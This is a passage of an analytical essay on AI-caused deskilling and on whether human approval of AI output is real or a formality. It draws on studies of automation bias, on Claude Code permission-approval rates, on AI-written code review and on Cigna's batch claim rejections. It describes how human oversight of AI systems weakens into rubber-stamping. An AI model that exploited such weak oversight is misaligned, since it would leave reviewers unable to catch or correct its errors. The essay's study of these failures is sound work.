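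Candelon and colleagues conclude that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem but learned little about AI, cyborgs became better at using AI and maintained their existing expertise, and self-automators gained neither kind of skill. This fits the Trio experiment, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers describe no test of what the consultants could do afterwards without AI. They inferred what people had learned from how they worked, and a consultant who argued with GPT-4 at length may have learned a lot about the industry or only about GPT-4.

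Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Some cyborgs sensibly asked the AI to check its own answer, but its confident justification persuaded them to accept a wrong one. The centaurs may have been stronger analysts to begin with, so their way of working may not have caused their accuracy. But the cyborgs' mistakes show why constant exchange with the AI is a poor substitute for an independent view, since they were involved at every step and some still couldn't tell that the AI was wrong.

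### A shared page

If the form of collaboration matters, designers might steer people towards better forms. Ocampo, Bown and Grace, in *Beyond chat*, suspected that a chat window reduces the writer to making requests, so they built a system with a chat window next to a page that both the person and the AI could edit. In their test, 23 visitors to a Sydney museum each wrote a very short science fiction story, eleven using the shared page and twelve using only the chat.

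Participants with the shared page were more likely to report that the story contained their own words, and less likely to think that the AI had done most of the work. In the chat-only group, one person described the AI's role as "Everything". Another compared the process to handing over a cake recipe and felt like they were cheating. With so few participants, though, none of the differences in ratings was statistically significant.

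In a second study, 25 people used an improved version, with no comparison group. Most enjoyed it, and several felt they had more control than with ordinary chatbots. But one participant, who loved the experience, was no longer sure which parts of the text were hers. Two people had the AI do most of the writing and thought the shared page made no difference, so a design that makes it easier to take part doesn't ensure that people will.

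Ocampo and colleagues suggest that such editors can help preserve creative skills. That may be true, but they measured how much people felt they had contributed, not their skill. Participants could be right that they wrote more of the story and still be no better at writing the next one. Typing the text themselves doesn't necessarily make people more skilled, as with the programmers who typed out the AI's code. To test the claim, the researchers would have to bring both groups back, perhaps a month later, and have them write a story without AI.

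### When losing a skill takes away power

Under Sharma and colleagues' account, a sailor who has switched from the stars to satellite navigation has lost no power, because she doesn't need the old skill to perceive, judge or act on her values. This test is useful because critics who apply it won't treat every forgotten technique as a loss of power.

A doctor who can no longer recognise the machine's errors is a harder case. Suppose that among 1,000 growths, an AI system highlights 900. A skilled doctor working alone finds 700. Working with the system, she confirms its 900 and also spots 60 of the 100 it missed. After years of relying on it, she spots only 20 of them. (These numbers are invented.)

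| Who examines the patients | Growths found out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| skilled doctor alone | 700 |
| AI system alone | 900 |
| AI system and a doctor who has lost the skill | 920 |
| AI system and a skilled doctor | 960 |

Patients are much better off with the deskilled doctor and her machine than with the skilled doctor alone, so a hospital would be wrong to throw the system out to protect her expertise. But 40 people now have a growth that she would once have found, and she sincerely tells them that everything looks fine. This is disempowering by the test Sharma and colleagues propose, because she lost a skill she needed to see what was there.

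However, their definition is based on outcomes rather than capacities. Oddly, this means that a deskilled doctor has lost no power on a day when the machine makes no mistakes, because her beliefs are as accurate as anyone's. A patient choosing a doctor would want to know about the lost skill before it mattered, so capacity is worth tracking separately, even while everything is going well.

Satellite navigation is so easy to accept because sailors can notice its failures without knowing anything about stars. If the receiver fails, the screen usually goes blank, and if it gives a wrong position, the coast isn't where it should be. But a growth that nobody saw gives the doctor no sign of the mistake, and years may pass before the patient falls ill. So whether people can safely lose a skill seems to depend a great deal on whether they can catch the errors another way.

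A hospital could catch mistakes without relying on the same doctor, by running a second AI system that makes different mistakes or having another doctor review a sample of the recordings. Any one doctor's loss of skill would then matter less, although somebody would still need to be good enough to judge which system was right when the two disagreed. The official probably needs to keep the ability to recognise when a map fails residents without cars. She can still do that after losing the ability to draw the map, unless recognising a bad map depends on having drawn some. The results on finding errors in code suggest that it might.

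Losing a skill also differs from never having learned it. Unlike the Polish doctors, a trainee who has always worked with the highlights has no years of unaided practice to fall back on. Fan argues that societies have recovered from past changes in technology largely because education gave the next generation the skills it needed. If so, the most worrying losses could be among people who don't appear in any before-and-after comparison because they have never worked without AI. Anticipatory disinvestment would increase their number.

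### Whether people stick with the harder way

A protective design only helps people who use it, and Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep programmers from using AI even when the experiment depended on it. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it. In the second, they gave stricter warnings, and about a quarter still did. They had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Some of the self-automators among the consultants presumably could also have done more of the work themselves, but they left it to AI even though they knew that the researchers were evaluating them.

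Pupils have the same temptation at home. A school can provide a tutor that only gives hints, but ordinary chatbots will give the answer. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, pupils spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their results improved on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. This is the pattern one would expect if many pupils were getting their answers elsewhere, but the timing doesn't prove that ChatGPT was responsible, and FutureEd notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

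Going back to unaided work can also be unpleasant. Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which 3,562 people did short writing tasks, such as a social media post or a performance review, with or without AI, and then moved on to another task. AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement didn't carry over when people worked alone. People who had used AI also felt less motivated and more bored when they returned to solo work, although they felt more in control. These are self-reports after brief tasks, so they can't show that interest in a real job fades. If it does, the people who most need practice without AI would be the least inclined to do it.

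One response is for designers to add "productive friction" to AI products, such as pauses and questions. Goodarzi (2026) proposes this in *Peeling Back the Layers*, borrowing a comparison of AI to steroids, sneakers and a coach. Steroids boost performance now but may do harm later, sneakers help without harm, and a coach makes people better. She thinks many current products work like steroids. She cites a system called CoQuest, whose delays gave researchers time to think about several research questions and led to better ones.

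Fan's paper is a theoretical framework with no experiment of its own, and friction can fail to help learners. It describes a semester-long trial of 329 students in which Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) compared feedback that told students what to change with prompts that only asked them to reflect. Students who got direct feedback had nearly three times the odds of revising their work. Many beginners didn't know what to do with the reflective questions. Pausing teaches little to someone who has no idea how to begin, and they may switch to another program.

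The harder way isn't always much slower or less popular, however. The programmers who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, only two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything, and they were faster than the average programmer without AI. Programmers in both groups enjoyed the tasks, and some AI users said afterwards that they had been "lazy" and wished they had paid more attention. Pupils with GPT Tutor did far better in practice than those with GPT Base, so they had little reason during the lesson to think they had the worse tool. As agents take over longer jobs, though, the harder way will probably take more than a few extra minutes, and few people will do a week's work out of curiosity alone when a machine could finish it overnight.

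Whether people use AI in ways that protect their skills depends largely on incentives. Some companies already offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but pupils can turn them off, and a company that judges its assistant by user ratings may have little reason to make them the default. Schools can still give pupils a reason to build their own skills by setting supervised tests without AI, which pupils who let a chatbot do their work are likely to fail. Most employers have no such test and see only the finished work, which can look as good as before, or better, even as the worker's skill declines.

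A hospital could have its doctors practice finding growths without AI, at no risk to patients. Each month, they could review recorded examinations with the AI's highlights switched off, then check which growths they had missed. This would also show the hospital early if their detection rate was falling. But the doctors would be paid for hours when they weren't treating patients, so a hospital under pressure to shorten its waiting list would probably drop the exercise unless an insurer or regulator required it.

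## Whether human approval is real or a formality

A doctor who practises without AI may keep the skill to spot a growth it has missed, but her patients benefit only if she has time to look and the authority to overrule it. A signature is poor evidence of that authority. It also doesn't show whether an official had a week to read a transport plan or only two hours.

To tell real approval from a formality, we have to ask whether the approver would have found out if the work had been faulty, and whether their refusal would have changed what happened. Almost anyone can decline to click a button, so that alone doesn't show that the approver could have decided otherwise in a way that matters.

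### What an approver needs

Suppose an AI system at a benefits office recommends which claimants should lose their payments, and an officer approves each recommendation. She can catch a wrong recommendation only if she has time to read the file, some information from outside the system, and the competence to judge the case. She also needs the power to reject the recommendation without being penalized.

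Having plenty of time, information or knowledge usually doesn't make up for lacking one of the others. If the system's summary lists a claimant's missed appointment, and the officer can't see the letter showing that he was in hospital, she could study the summary for an hour and still approve a mistake. The textbook authors who approved 40 chapters a month knew their history well but had too little time to apply it.

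Penalties for refusing are easy to overlook because they needn't look like punishment. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a two-page report, an officer with a daily target loses part of her evening each time she refuses, even though nobody has forbidden it. Refusing still has to carry some burden, since careless refusals also do harm. A reasonable test is whether a well-founded refusal leaves her worse off than an unfounded approval.

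A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether she has what she needs to make a real decision. If she approves 99 per cent of an AI's recommendations, 99 per cent may be sound, or she may be reading none of them. Her manager could learn more by adding recommendations with known errors to her queue and counting how many she stops. He could also check what happened to the recommendations she refused. If they came back a week later and a colleague approved them, her refusals didn't change the outcome.

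### Seventy-two seconds per case

Now suppose the officer has 300 recommendations to get through in six hours. That is 21,600 seconds, or 72 seconds each if she never takes a break. If 5 per cent of the recommendations are faulty, her pile contains 15 bad ones. If she catches 40 per cent of those, she stops six and approves nine. More generally,

faults approved = N × f × (1 − c),

where N is the number of outputs, f is the share that are faulty and c is the share of faults she catches.

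Her review still lets six people keep money they would have lost, and it lowers the share of faulty decisions among those she approves from 5 per cent to about 3. But nine others lose their payments in decisions that she signed and, on paper, considered individually. She will probably also refuse some sound recommendations. If she refuses just 2 per cent of the 285 sound ones, she will make about six mistaken refusals, and her manager will see that half of her refusals were wrong.

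If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 36 a day, and the office would need more than eight officers to check all 300. It presumably bought the system to avoid employing them. She could instead check 36 cases picked at random and let the rest through. On average she would find fewer than two of the 15 faults, even if she caught every fault in the cases she checked, so skimming everything protects more claimants that day. But the random check would give her a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong, which skimming can't. With that estimate and the power to halt the whole pile until somebody fixed the system, she would have more real authority than she gets from signing all 300 cases.

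### Why people let faults through

Even a conscientious officer might catch only 40 per cent of faults, because people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate.

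Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found something similar with a chatbot. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people short reasoning problems that tempt people towards an obvious but wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and, with equal confidence, the tempting wrong answer to others.

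In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. People with access to one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer incorrectly. Those with access rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were false.

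Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*: a person stops working out an answer and adopts the machine's as her own. They mean something broader than automation bias. The 79.8 per cent figure probably exaggerates how much of this the chatbot caused, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence that the chatbot misled people who would otherwise have got the answer right.

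More time didn't seem to make people more sceptical. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. They solved fewer problems, but when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 72 per cent of the time, about as often as people with no time limit (75 per cent). An officer needs time to check, but she may not use it unless she has a reason to doubt the system.

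The third experiment gave participants such a reason by offering them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and telling them immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent for people without the money or the feedback. So 40 per cent isn't a harsh guess for the benefits officer, who seldom finds out which of her approvals were mistakes. But unlike the participants, she has training and a real claimant to think about, and her cases aren't trick questions. Her employer would have to measure her catch rate, because a laboratory test can't establish it.

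Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a system can be sensible if it is usually better than the person. That may be a good reason to let the system decide, but the office is then relying on the system's accuracy and shouldn't tell claimants that an officer's judgement protects them.

### How programmers approve an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents face the officer's problem many times an hour. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it acted, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users turned on automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per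 cent of its steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic takes this to mean that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this reading, because people who had stopped watching would be unlikely to interrupt more.

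A sceptic would say that experienced users have grown complacent. Interrupting often doesn't mean interrupting at the right moments, and the harmful steps may be among the 91 per cent they don't interrupt. The figures also compare different people, because programmers who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic notes, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

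Later figures from the company support the sceptic's view, at least about step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, though the people who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. At the overall rate of 13.6 per cent, the benefits officer would stop about two of her 15 faulty recommendations and sign the rest.

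The testers had less to lose than real programmers because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify a new default that replaces most approval requests with an automated check, and the company benefits if its agents can work longer without stopping. Even so, Anthropic has concluded that much of the human approval its own product used to ask for was a formality.

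The same users rejected 39 per cent of the *plans* that Claude presented before starting work. Some of those plans may have been poor, and rejecting one may often have meant asking for a small change. Even so, people who approved nearly every individual command were still willing to refuse a plan. They can compare a plan with what they wanted and change it before anyone has spent hours on it. Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may therefore leave them with more authority than asking them to approve everything.

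### Twice as many changes to review

Approval can also become less thorough across a whole organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Merged pull requests are proposed changes to a program that the company has accepted, normally after a colleague has reviewed them.

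The company roughly reached the target after ten months. By then AI had written around 90 per cent of the changes, and each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| at least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
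| an AI system reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that developers merged fell slightly, from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share they later had to undo didn't rise.

One reading is that human review was turning into a formality. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the period. Reviewers commented on more changes than before, about 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the 100, but the number without any comments roughly quadrupled, from 61 to 245. The steady merge rate does not rule this reading out, because careless reviewers would also accept nearly everything.

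Alternatively, the company may have moved its checking to machines and lost nothing by it. If bad code had been getting through, developers should have had to undo more of it. He and colleagues also found that changes with an AI label received about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. These changes also took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging, which suggests that reviewers took the AI's work seriously.

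These findings are compatible, because reviewers may give AI-written changes a little more attention than the rest while giving every change less than they used to. The undo rate is better evidence than the merge rate, but it only captures faults that somebody notices and reverses. A flaw in how a program handles customers' data might stay hidden for years. He and his co-authors see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality.

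Silent approvals matter more for human authority than changes that no person reviewed. A company that sends a change through automated review has openly handed over the decision, and no reviewer's name suggests that a person made it. When a colleague approves a change without comment, she has vouched for it, but the record doesn't show whether she read it carefully and found nothing to say or never opened it.

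Findings from other software studies are also mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' changes faster than human ones on average, yet the changes from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted changes in the open-source projects it studied closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people across 224 organisations reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

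### Cigna's claim reviews

People were signing off on decisions without reading them carefully before coding agents became a concern. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Laws in many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx, which compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company would pay for and flagged any mismatch. Its doctors then signed the rejections in batches.

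According to the report, which drew on internal records, Cigna doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 rejections took about ten seconds. The benefits officer's 72 seconds would be 60 times the average in the report.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that used no AI and helped doctors get paid faster for common, low-cost procedures. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't stop anyone from getting care.

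Part of this reply is fair. Checking that two codes match doesn't take a medical degree or much time, and an insurer that paid doctors to study every cheap blood test would pass the cost on to its customers. But this supports dropping the doctor's review, not signing one that hardly took place. The patient may already have had the treatment, and after a rejection he may have to pay for it himself. He is entitled to think that a doctor looked at his case, and a doctor can't open a file in 1.2 seconds. The doctors were competent and, as far as anyone has shown, had the formal power to refuse, but they apparently lacked time and information.

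### Oversight as a cover, and the person who takes the blame

Rules that require human approval may do harm if approvers so often can't do the job. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. By assuming that people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

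Suppose the benefits office wants to buy a system that is wrong about one claimant in 20. Councillors would probably object to a machine that takes money from people by mistake. The office replies that an officer makes every final decision. That makes the objection less persuasive, and nobody asks how many mistakes the officer will catch. The vendor can describe its product as mere advice, and the office can say that a human decided. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review.

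Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agencies. It isn't a reason to remove the officer, since she still saves six people a day from a wrongful decision and gives claimants someone to complain to. Green's argument depends only on the weaker claim that her presence can't make an otherwise unacceptable system acceptable.

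People may also blame the officer for the system's errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in the officer's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But nothing in the control room showed them that a crucial valve was in the wrong position, they had to infer the water level from a misleading tank reading, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. The operators had real power to intervene but lacked the information to use it well, yet newspapers reported the accident as human error.

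Elish's other cases include the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. After Elish's paper came out, prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

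Blame may give approvers a reason to check, as some employers would argue, but they also need the time and ability to do it. Participants whom Shaw and Nave paid for right answers checked more, but they had enough time and could work out the answers if they tried. The benefits officer would still have only 72 seconds, even if she were threatened. She might protect herself by refusing every doubtful case until she missed her target, or by finding another job.

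### How the law tells real from nominal roles

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to, but a company relying on either exception must still let people ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

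The word "solely" creates the temptation that Green describes. If a purely automated decision falls under the article and one with a human signature doesn't, the cheapest way to escape it is to hire someone to sign. European data protection authorities anticipated this. They said in their guidance that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of reasoning to Uber, which had cut off drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic.

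In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, can therefore still apply when a person gives the final approval, if the outcome is in effect determined by the score.

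This is close to asking whether the bank clerk could have decided otherwise, though the judgment leaves open how much reliance counts as "strongly". A clerk who follows the score 97 per cent of the time may be deferring to it or may usually agree with it, and the officer's approval rate is ambiguous in the same way. The protection may also narrow, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that companies could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

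British law now makes this distinction. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The relevant provisions came into force in February 2026. The wording appears to cover the officer's 72-second approvals better than "solely" does.

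But less now depends on passing the test, because the Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old general restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. An employer therefore has less reason to pretend that a person decided, which may reduce the number of nominal approvers. However, fewer people will have a human decide their case initially, and a claimant who contests the result will depend on a reviewer who needs everything the original officer needed.

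American copyright law distinguishes real authors from nominal ones by their contribution to a work, not their authority over it. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

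Most people who work with AI name themselves as authors, so the harder question is how much they must do to count as one. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control over the result to make her its author, even if she revises them many times. The Office had refused to register the AI-generated parts of Jason Allen's prize-winning picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, although he told it he had used at least 624 prompts. It does protect what a person visibly adds, changes or arranges. In January 2025 it also registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had chosen and combined many AI-generated fragments.

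Allen had complete authority over his picture in one sense, since he could reject any version and did reject hundreds. The Copyright Office treats this as selecting from a machine's output, which it doesn't consider enough for authorship. Someone can agree with Allen that the Office undervalues direction and still think that being able to reject a picture is different from making it.

Applicants must tell the Copyright Office about any substantial AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, but the Office mostly has to trust what they report. A person who submits an AI-generated novel as entirely her own may well receive a registration certificate, and keep it until someone with a reason to challenge her asks to see the drafts.
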